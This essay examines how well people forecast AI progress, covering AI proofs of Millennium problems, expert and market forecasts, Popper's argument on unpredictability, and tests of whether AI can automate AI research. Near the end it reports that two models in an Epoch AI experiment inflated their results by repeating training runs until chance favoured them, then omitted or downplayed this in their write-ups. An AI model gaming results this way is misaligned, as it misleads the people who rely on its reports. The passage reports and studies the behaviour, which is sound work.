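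| Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap | OpenAI proved in October 2026 that the theory exists; the mass gap is open |
| P versus NP | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |
| Hodge conjecture | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |

So three problems and half of a fourth remain.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which specialists had relied on. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in which you look for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions. According to the hypothesis, every method for solving all such puzzles must take exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the number of steps for n unknowns grows like cⁿ for some c greater than 1. Many theorems about how hard other problems are assumed the hypothesis and have now lost their support.

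This surprised people in a different way from the Riemann proof, because many theorists had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and it was false. Most mathematicians had been right that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had misjudged only how long a proof would take. As 陳 notes, the refutation doesn't settle P versus NP. For example, a method that takes 2 to the power √n steps needs fewer steps than one that takes cⁿ, for any c greater than 1, once n is large enough, but it is still much too slow to count as quick in the sense that P versus NP requires.

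### From 2067 to 2035, and then a proof

Metaculus users had been forecasting for years when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved. The table combines the median from the 2021 essay, a snapshot shown beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), and the later figures collected in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Expected solution |
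|---|---|
| 2021 | 2067 |
| November 2025 | 2059 |
| July 2026 | 2040s |
| Shortly before 20 November 2026 | 2035 |

These forecasts always moved in the right direction, but far too slowly. The last one was still about nine years too late, even though OpenAI had already announced the Navier–Stokes result and released hundreds of other mathematics papers. Mowshowitz thinks it is slightly unfair to treat the numbers as up to date, because many people forecast once and never return to update their forecast. The crowds were also tiny. Only 21 people had contributed to the November 2025 snapshot, in which the forecast date for solving P versus NP was 2072.

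In that snapshot, forecasters expected the next Millennium problem to be solved in September 2031, with a range from October 2028 to February 2036. They gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve it. If a proof alone counts as a solution, the problem was solved before the earliest date in that range.

People who followed the work closely were little better at predicting it over short periods. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but had found a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* said the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the proof came three months later.

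Claude was no better at forecasting its own work. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. The logarithmic penalty for that answer is −ln(0.0005) = 7.6, compared with 2.5 for a forecast of 8 percent. Mowshowitz adds that Claude's biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone was asking.

Alpöge describes one successful prediction. While extending an earlier OpenAI result, Alpöge saw how accurately the model had handled a difficult kind of equation and "immediately understood" that Navier–Stokes would be solved. Alpöge reported this only after the event, so it can't be scored as a prediction. It fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition, since someone who works with these models every day gets quick feedback on what they can do. But Alpöge became confident about the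 Riemann hypothesis only in the middle of proving it.

After the proof, forecasts for other problems changed abruptly. On one betting market, the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5 percent to above 50 percent within a week. Mowshowitz thought that 5 percent had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction. The age-based rule gives a 55-year-old problem about a 2 percent chance of being solved in the roughly thirteen months that were left. Traders had good reason to ignore that figure, but they had only a few weeks of relevant history to use instead.

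### Ten percent by 2027

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. They answered in August and September 2025. The median expert gave 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

All three groups gave similar answers. For 2030, the median was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters. Such close agreement is unusual for questions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress more than experts did over the 18 months to October 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The experts may have had less of an advantage here because few of them are likely to have worked on problems like these.

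The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them thought AI had at least an even chance by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10 percent or less. For 2040, the highest tenth of forecasts were 95 percent or more and the lowest tenth were 10 percent or less.

Much of the argument was about a remark that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in January 2025. He said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Optimists on the panel treated the remark as strong evidence, while sceptics either didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on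 these problems.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026, about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. His prediction was off by only a couple of months, and the press had correctly guessed the problem, but a different company reached a result first. After the announcement, the Clay president's assessment from 15 months earlier no longer held.

Panellists also disagreed about whether success in competitions was useful evidence. One sceptic, a mathematician, pointed out that Olympiad problems are meant for gifted teenagers to solve in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. AI systems were then solving fewer than one in ten of the hardest FrontierMath questions. The optimists answered that mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the results. They expected that better versions of existing language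 models could solve such a problem, especially with tools such as Lean and some human help.

Many sceptics thought that language models could only apply known techniques, and that real progress would take an entirely new architecture. A few objected more specifically that reinforcement learning needs problems that someone can grade, and that it wasn't obvious such training could take a model past the best human mathematicians.

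The optimists were right about capability. The Riemann proof came from a language model, a human partner and Lean, essentially the combination they had described. The sceptics' other main argument, about the prize rules, has held up much better.

### Solved, but not resolved

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who gave 2 percent for 2027 because of the two-year wait in those rules, was much more optimistic than the panel about later dates. Mayland gave 40 percent for 2030, about twice the median, and 80 percent for 2040.

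In the interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, Mayland first considered how quickly the problems had been solved in the past. "One solution in 25 years" seemed to Mayland the wrong base rate, because the problems existed long before the prizes did. They had been around for about a century on average, and mathematicians had solved one of them, so progress wasn't rapid. Mayland then looked at mathematical benchmarks, but didn't know how relevant they were.

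Hassabis's remark influenced the forecast the most. Mayland's prediction about a mathematical problem came to depend partly on whether Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was a serious person. Mayland also thought there was a pretty good chance of extremely powerful AI by 2040.

The last step was a "pre-mortem", in which forecasters imagine that they turned out to be wrong and ask why. Mayland might have believed too much hype, or might have overestimated how hard the problems are for a machine, since some things that are very hard for people are easy for computers. The second mistake seemed more likely, because DeepMind was already using its AI on the problem and the AI wasn't going to get worse.

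That reasoning looks good now, but it may not earn Mayland points. The panel's question resolves as yes only if the Clay institute recognises a solution. If AI merely assisted, five specialists in the field must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

In everyday terms, AI had solved a Millennium problem by the autumn of 2026. Because of the two-year wait, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as no. The same forecasts therefore get opposite verdicts:

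| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if the question resolves as no | Brier score for "AI solves one by then" |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Median expert, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Judging Mayland by the right-hand column would be unfair, because Mayland was answering the question as written. The median expert's 10 percent is harder to interpret. It is too high for anyone who noticed the two-year wait, so some experts probably missed the wait or answered the everyday question instead. Either way, the median reflects both the experts' views about AI and how they treated the waiting period.

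The 2030 question could still resolve either way. If a qualifying outlet publishes a version of the Riemann proof by the end of 2028, the required two years can pass in time. But the Clay Mathematics Institute took about seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar wait would last until late 2033. The institute defended the "unhurried nature" of its process in its December statement, so people who gave AI a low chance by 2030 may still be scored as correct.

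People can disagree about whether a problem has been solved even in the everyday sense of the word. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's proof shows that the flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite within a finite time. The proof uses a specially designed outside force on the fluid. Scientific American judged that this solves the problem as the Clay institute wrote it, but not as many experts had imagined it. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a result that uses no such force, but by late November they hadn't released the computer calculations it depends on.

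Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has stricter rules still, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In the November 2025 snapshot, the median answer from 20 forecasters was June 2035. The Riemann proof may not qualify because Alpöge had a part in it, so that forecast could still be about right.

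### Whether computing power can buy ideas

The Navier–Stokes problem is the clearest case of a company getting an answer by spending a lot of money. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but didn't contribute subject expertise.

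That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work by one person. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's time, and the agents may have repeated a lot of one another's work. But the figure shows why it no longer makes sense to measure a problem's age in years. Suppose past work on a problem adds up to 50 years at the current rate. If the chance of a solution depends on effort, the age-based rule gives an even chance of a solution within another 50 years at that rate, or within 5 years if AI raises the rate tenfold.

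When the method is already known, more searching seems to bring steady gains. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation, and its "rank" measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. This is grind in Armstrong and Sotala's sense, since each new record is the same kind of result as the last. But it is still unknown whether ranks have an upper limit, and no list of record-breaking curves can prove that they don't.

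The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Claude failed in the summer and succeeded in the autumn, perhaps because of a better model, more computing power, the argument that OpenAI released in October or Alpöge's idea of how to use it. If computing power made the difference, a company that knew how much a proof would take could have planned for it. If Alpöge's analogy made the difference, the proof depended on an unpredictable human insight, much as it would have in 1950. The published account gives some support to both explanations but doesn't distinguish between them.

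Insight can also become predictable through the same averaging that makes grind predictable, if AI systems attempt enough problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers at once, which prompted *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Suppose AI systems attempt 1,000 open problems in a year, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success. The expected number solved is 100, and the typical error is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. A forecaster could then predict the total to within about 10 percent without knowing which problems would be solved.

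The formula assumes that the problems are solved independently, but one better model can solve a whole batch of them, and a weakness that all the models share can leave another batch unsolved. The total would be less predictable than the formula suggests, for the same reason that five benchmark forecasts in one year aren't five separate tests.

A proper test would start with a public list of open problems, fixed before any model had tried them. Researchers would run the same model on all of them with different amounts of computing power and publish the failures along with the successes. If the share of problems solved rose smoothly with computing power, and the curve correctly predicted the result of a run ten times larger, mathematical discovery would have become predictable from a trend, much as the cost of solar panels is. New ideas would still be the limiting factor if the share levelled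 off until someone trained a new kind of model or a person suggested the right approach.

The successes announced so far can't replace this test. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months, either by AI or by people who relied on it heavily. This shows a remarkable change in what AI can do, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts. Even a reliable success rate would be of limited use for predicting when any single famous problem will be solved. If a problem has a 10 percent chance of being solved each year, the average wait is ten years, with a standard deviation of about ten years.

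## Can anyone predict past a change of method?

A new AI method is a new idea, so its arrival may be as hard to predict as the date of a famous proof. If so, people should forecast AI progress well while one method keeps improving, but badly when another takes over. A fair test would compare forecasts that looked equally far ahead and check whether errors were clearly larger when a new method arrived during the forecast period. Whoever runs the test must also set the arrival dates of new methods without looking at those errors.

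### The wheel that nobody could predict

The strongest argument for the claim comes from philosophy. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. He was attacking people, such as Marxists, who thought that history followed laws and that these laws revealed its next stages. A blog post, Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes Popper's outline, which goes roughly like this:

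- The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
- No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
- Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

Popper thought this was true "for strictly logical reasons", however clever the forecaster. His argument rests mostly on the claim that we can't predict what we will come to know, because anyone who could work out today exactly what scientists will discover in 2030 would already have discovered it. He held that neither scientists nor computers can predict their own future results.

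Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that describing the wheel has meant inventing it, so nobody will invent it later. MacIntyre called this kind of event "radical conceptual innovation" and, according to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, listed it as one of four sources of systematic unpredictability in human affairs.

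The same goes for the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Nobody in 2015 could have predicted it in full detail, because a full description would have been enough to build one.

### Forecasting the result without the invention

Popper's argument rules out describing the next method in advance, but people can still predict that someone will find one, or how well AI will do at some task by a certain date. Popper accepted that other kinds of social prediction were possible.

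The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted past a change of method when they got the total number of milestones about right. AI systems reached several of those milestones, including writing simple Python code, using transformers, which didn't exist when the researchers answered.

They were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Popper's limit should matter most here, because it's hard to say which tasks a method will suit without knowing anything about the method. Even the inventors of a method often don't know which tasks it will suit. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers built the transformer to beat existing translation systems, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. Developers first got reasoning models to work on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems.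 Someone who forecast translation scores perfectly in 2016 would still not have predicted most of what transformers later did.

Insiders are also a partial exception to the argument, because although they can't predict their own future discoveries in detail, they can predict what the public will learn next year if they have already learned it in private. OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was still open. Its staff presumably knew beforehand how good the model was, but the enthusiasts who had answered before the announcement didn't, and their FrontierMath forecasts were too low.

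### The danger of starting from today's AI

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks that many forecasters go wrong by starting from what AI can already do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives several examples:

- In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules for every contingency. Neural networks then learned many tasks that nobody knew how to spell out.
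- Later in the 2010s, economists described AI systems as "prediction machines", because most of the successful ones learned from labelled examples to make predictions. Then came systems that write and draw.
- In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It had no entries for answering questions, reading comprehension, programming, mathematics or making images, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

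These examples show different things. Frey and Osborne were writing a year after AlexNet's success at recognising photographs, so they had missed a change that was already under way. The phrase "prediction machines" holds up better than Erdil suggests, since a language model learns mainly by predicting the next word. People underestimated how much a machine could do by predicting words. Ng was describing the AI of 2016. In the same year, Grace's team asked researchers about programming and answering questions, so some people in the field had those abilities in mind.

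Erdil's best example is a calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7 percent in ten years. It goes roughly like this:

- Language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks, measured by wages.
- Automating them would be worth the cost in about 23 percent of those cases, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of all tasks.
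- Each automated task would need 30 percent less labour. Labour is about half the cost, so the total saving is 15 percent, which raises productivity on those tasks by 1/0.85 − 1 = 17.6 percent.
- The gain for the whole economy is 0.046 × 0.176, or about 0.8 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure.

Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for a technology like today's language models but better. But the 20 percent was based on what language models could do at the time, and the calculation holds it fixed for ten years. If AI could do half of all tasks and all of those were worth automating, the same calculation would give about 9 percent. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, so nobody can score it yet.

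### Reasoning from the brain

For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil would start from how hard the task is. The human brain shows that a certain amount of computing power is enough, and he estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so learning what an adult knows takes about 10²⁴ operations. Developers first used more computation than that to train a model in about 2023. They also have enough data for most tasks, but they still need a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

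That algorithm is exactly the kind of discovery that nobody can describe in advance, but Erdil still puts a probability on it. Evolution found one using less than 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit he takes from thermodynamics. AI developers had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by early 2025. Suppose the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between what they have already used and the upper limit. If s is the power of ten they have reached, and their total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, then

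Chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 = 3/(45 − s)

This gives 20 percent if s is 30 and 16 percent if it is 26. Erdil halves the 20 percent to 10 in case the whole approach is wrong. He then says the real figure should be significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The result isn't very sensitive to the upper limit. Replacing that limit with 10⁴¹, Cotra's estimate for evolution, raises the result from 20 percent to 27 percent. The bigger assumption is that developers search for algorithms by using up computation, which treats insight as the product of laborious search. The method also relies on some extrapolation, since the 1,000-fold growth is a projection. Cotra also reasoned from the brain, and her forecast went wrong because the trend she used for algorithms was wrong.

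Erdil's prediction that AI would do scientific reasoning before it mastered physical skills is easier to check. He expected this order because evolution had much longer to make people good at seeing and moving than at reasoning. Twenty months later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while Erdil was still forecasting when robots would fold laundry at human speed. But someone who extended the trend could have predicted the same order, since reasoning models had already made large gains in mathematics by early 2025.

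Erdil still thinks extrapolation is often the better way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do passably. The benchmark record gives this rule mixed support. Forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH when the best score was about 7 percent, as the rule would suggest, but they did well on FrontierMath, where the best score started at 2 percent.

### New methods as a rate

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of language models, think AI needs a new paradigm. Some people who share this view conclude that human-level AI must be far away. Scott Alexander replies to them in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI needs a new paradigm and asks how long the wait would be.

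He applies the age-based rule to the transformer, which was nine years old in 2026. The rule gives an even chance of something equally important within nine more years, and a 25 percent chance within a third of that time, since 3/(9 + 3) = 25 percent. For a change as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is even within 16 years and 25 percent within about five. Someone who believes human-level AI needs such a breakthrough should therefore still take seriously the possibility of getting it by about 2030.

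Alexander also thinks a new method would take less time to matter than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building larger models. They now have the data centres, so they could train a very large version of a new design quickly. More people than ever work on AI, and AI itself has started to help them. He therefore calls the age-based rule a "useful upper bound" on the wait.

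The result depends a lot on the starting date. Here is the chance that the rule gives for a change within three years, as seen from 2026:

| What the forecaster counts from | Starting date | Chance of a change within three years |
|---|---|---|
| The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 | 4% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 16% |
| The transformer | 2017 | 25% |
| Large-scale language models | 2019 | 30% |
| Chatbots | 2022 | 43% |
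| Reasoning models | 2024 | 60% |

Some of this range is legitimate, because a successor to deep learning would be a bigger event than a successor to chatbots. But a forecaster who wants to know when the current trend will change has to pick a row, and the rule gives no way to choose one. In another Astral Codex Ten essay, on how long AI's rapid improvement will last, Alexander mentions both 2017 and 2019 as starting dates. He uses 2019, which gives a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two years. Starting in 2017 would give 18 percent, and starting with reasoning models would give 50 percent.

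### Which inventions make the list

Alexander lists the discoveries that led to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. The list leaves out expert systems, programs built on rules from human specialists, which many companies in the 1980s thought were the future of AI. It also leaves out the 1986 work that popularised backpropagation, the procedure still used to train neural networks. Adding either would break up the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010 and change the apparent rate of discovery.

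Even the transformer doesn't have a clear date, because researchers were already using its main ingredient, attention, before 2017. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, it was less of a surprise than MacIntyre's wheel, and a well-informed observer might have guessed that something like it was coming.

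A list of inventions can also leave out the main source of progress. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Patel reports that better data explained more, mostly because people had found better ways to filter text and produce artificial examples. Those improvements came gradually and don't appear on anyone's list of eras. But the comparison starts two years after the transformer was introduced, so it can't show how much the transformer contributed.

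### Smooth records, until they stop

If progress stayed smooth when methods changed, forecasters wouldn't need to predict the changes. Alexander expects something like this. He thinks developers will stay with language models as long as larger ones keep getting better. If larger models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while developers try ideas they already have, and then progress to resume at the same rate.

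His example is the air speed record, which kept rising for decades as engineers moved from propellers to jets. A record is the best result any method has achieved so far. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one and affects the record only once it catches up, so the record needn't jump when methods change. But the new method must be improving faster than the old one when it catches up, so the record should then rise faster than it did just before the switch, at least for a while. Someone who extends the old method's latest rate of progress would therefore predict too little progress.

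The air speed record stopped rising when no new type of engine replaced the last one. It has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Someone using the age-based rule that year, some seventy years after the first powered flights, would have given the climb an even chance of lasting into the 2040s. Alexander acknowledges that the climb stopped, but argues that a good engineer could have worked out the limits of the last type of engine, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next one. The example therefore supports studying what drives a trend, and he recommends the age-based rule only for people who can't do that.

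AI has also stalled before. Funders cut back sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990, and each of these "AI winters" lasted years. The field now has far more researchers and money, which is a good reason to expect a shorter pause, but Alexander's "few months" is still a guess.

Progress can also change speed without a new method. METR studied how much AI was helping Anthropic's research and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research work. A forecast that extended the old trend from October 2025 would have been far too low a year later, even though reasoning models were still the main method.

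### The cases side by side

The forecasts with known results allow a rough test of the claim. The table uses three eras, which begin with deep learning in about 2012, scaled-up language models in about 2020 and reasoning models in late 2024.

| Forecast | Made in | Time until the result | Forecasters | New method in between? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 32 milestones reached | 2016 | 6½ years | Machine-learning researchers | Yes | Small: about 9 expected, 10 reached |
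| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 2020 | 5 years | Cotra | Yes, near the end | Large: 30% a year against about 200% |
| Best MATH score | 2021 | 1 year | Paid generalists | No | Large: 12.7% against 50.3% |
| Milestones that ChatGPT met | 2022 | Under 1 year | Machine-learning researchers | No | Large: expected in 4 to 10 years |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 3 years | Superforecasters and specialists | Yes | Large: chances of 2.3% and 8.6% |
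| Five benchmark scores | 2024–25 | 1 year | Enthusiasts | No | Mostly small |
| Pace of the *AI 2027* scenario | 2025 | Under 1 year | Forecasting group | No | Moderate: about 65% of the predicted pace |
| Date of a Riemann proof | 2025 | 1 year | Metaculus users | No | Large: 2059 against 2026 |

Large errors were about as common when a new method arrived during the forecast period (two of three forecasts) as when none did (three of five). The 2016 researchers made the best long-range forecast despite a change of method, while some of the worst forecasts were for only a year ahead.

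It's easy to make the claim look much better by relabeling the eras, without changing any forecast or result. Alexander counts chatbots as a new landmark in 2022. On that view ChatGPT was a change of method, and the researchers' error that year fits the claim. Minerva, the model that beat the MATH forecasts, wrote out its working before it answered, so a defender of the claim could say that reasoning models began there. The Riemann proof came from a language model working with Lean, and someone could call that a new method too. After these three changes, five of the six forecasts that met a new method have large errors, and the two that didn't meet one do not. A critic could relabel the eras to make the claim look worse, for example by saying that reasoning models came too late to explain Cotra's error.

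Another problem with the comparison, even with fixed eras, is that longer forecasts are more likely to span a new method. Alexander's list has three new landmarks in the 16 years after 2010. If they arrive at random at that rate, a one-year forecast has about a 17 percent chance of spanning one, and a ten-year forecast has about an 85 percent chance. Farmer and Lafond found that errors grow with time for technologies with a steady trend, so longer forecasts would look worse even if new methods didn't make forecasts less accurate.

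The forecasters also differed. Enthusiasts who expected fast progress made the good benchmark forecasts of 2024–25, while paid generalists made the bad ones of 2021. If the enthusiasts had forecast MATH in 2021, they might have done better while the same method was in use. The questions differed as well. Errors on separate milestones can cancel out in a total, as they did for the 2016 researchers, but not in a forecast of a single medal or proof.

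The FrontierMath question in the AI Digest survey is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Some people answered before OpenAI announced o3 and others answered after, all with the same deadline, and the later group's forecasts were closer to the actual result. This supports the weaker claim that forecasts improve once people have seen what a new method can do, but the two groups weren't chosen at random.

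### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

The latest forecasts show the same disagreement. On 13 November 2026, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

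Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Kokotajlo put the chance of that explosion above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

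Erdil had warned against timid extrapolation, yet he now had the later dates. These positions are compatible because reasoning from the brain can show what is possible without showing how soon people will achieve it. Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly about whether better AI could keep finding better algorithms with roughly the same computers and data. If it could, each improvement would speed up the next, and ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect this.

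If AI can invent new methods, calendar years are the wrong unit for the age-based rule, because AI could speed up research. At four times the usual speed, the nine-year wait for another advance like the transformer would shrink to a little over two years. If AI can only apply known methods, it will speed up the testing of ideas, but people will still have to come up with new ones.

Patel thinks AI will be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things as well as prove conjectures. AI companies mostly care whether a change makes a model better, and they can measure that. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

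The researcher Cindy Wu objected that choosing a good measure takes most of the work, because a system can learn to score well without becoming more capable. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which is already standard, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. But a measure only shows which of two methods is better, and someone still has to come up with the methods.

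### A training method that two models couldn't find

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked AI models to come up with something as good as a recent invention by human researchers that the models had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way for a model to teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

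Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15 percent, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Their notes show they knew the repeats would have this effect. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them.

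Coming up with the idea was only one obstacle. Owen and Bye also tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when the testers gave it the paper.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) had a similar result. Agents got six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

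These results are evidence against the idea that AI was already inventing its own successors in the autumn of 2026, but we can't infer much from them about how far off that is. SDPO is a single invention, and Epoch AI picked it after it had worked. Human researchers try many ideas that fail, so a fair comparison would require knowing how many researchers could match SDPO with the same 3,000 hours. SDPO is also a much smaller advance than the transformer. That makes the failure more striking, but it also means that passing the test wouldn't show that a model could find the next transformer. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other inventions, and Owen and Bye say that recent models already do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

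Some of the disagreement will be easier to judge by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research that year. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. The researchers in the 2016 survey had expected robots to fold laundry by about 2021.
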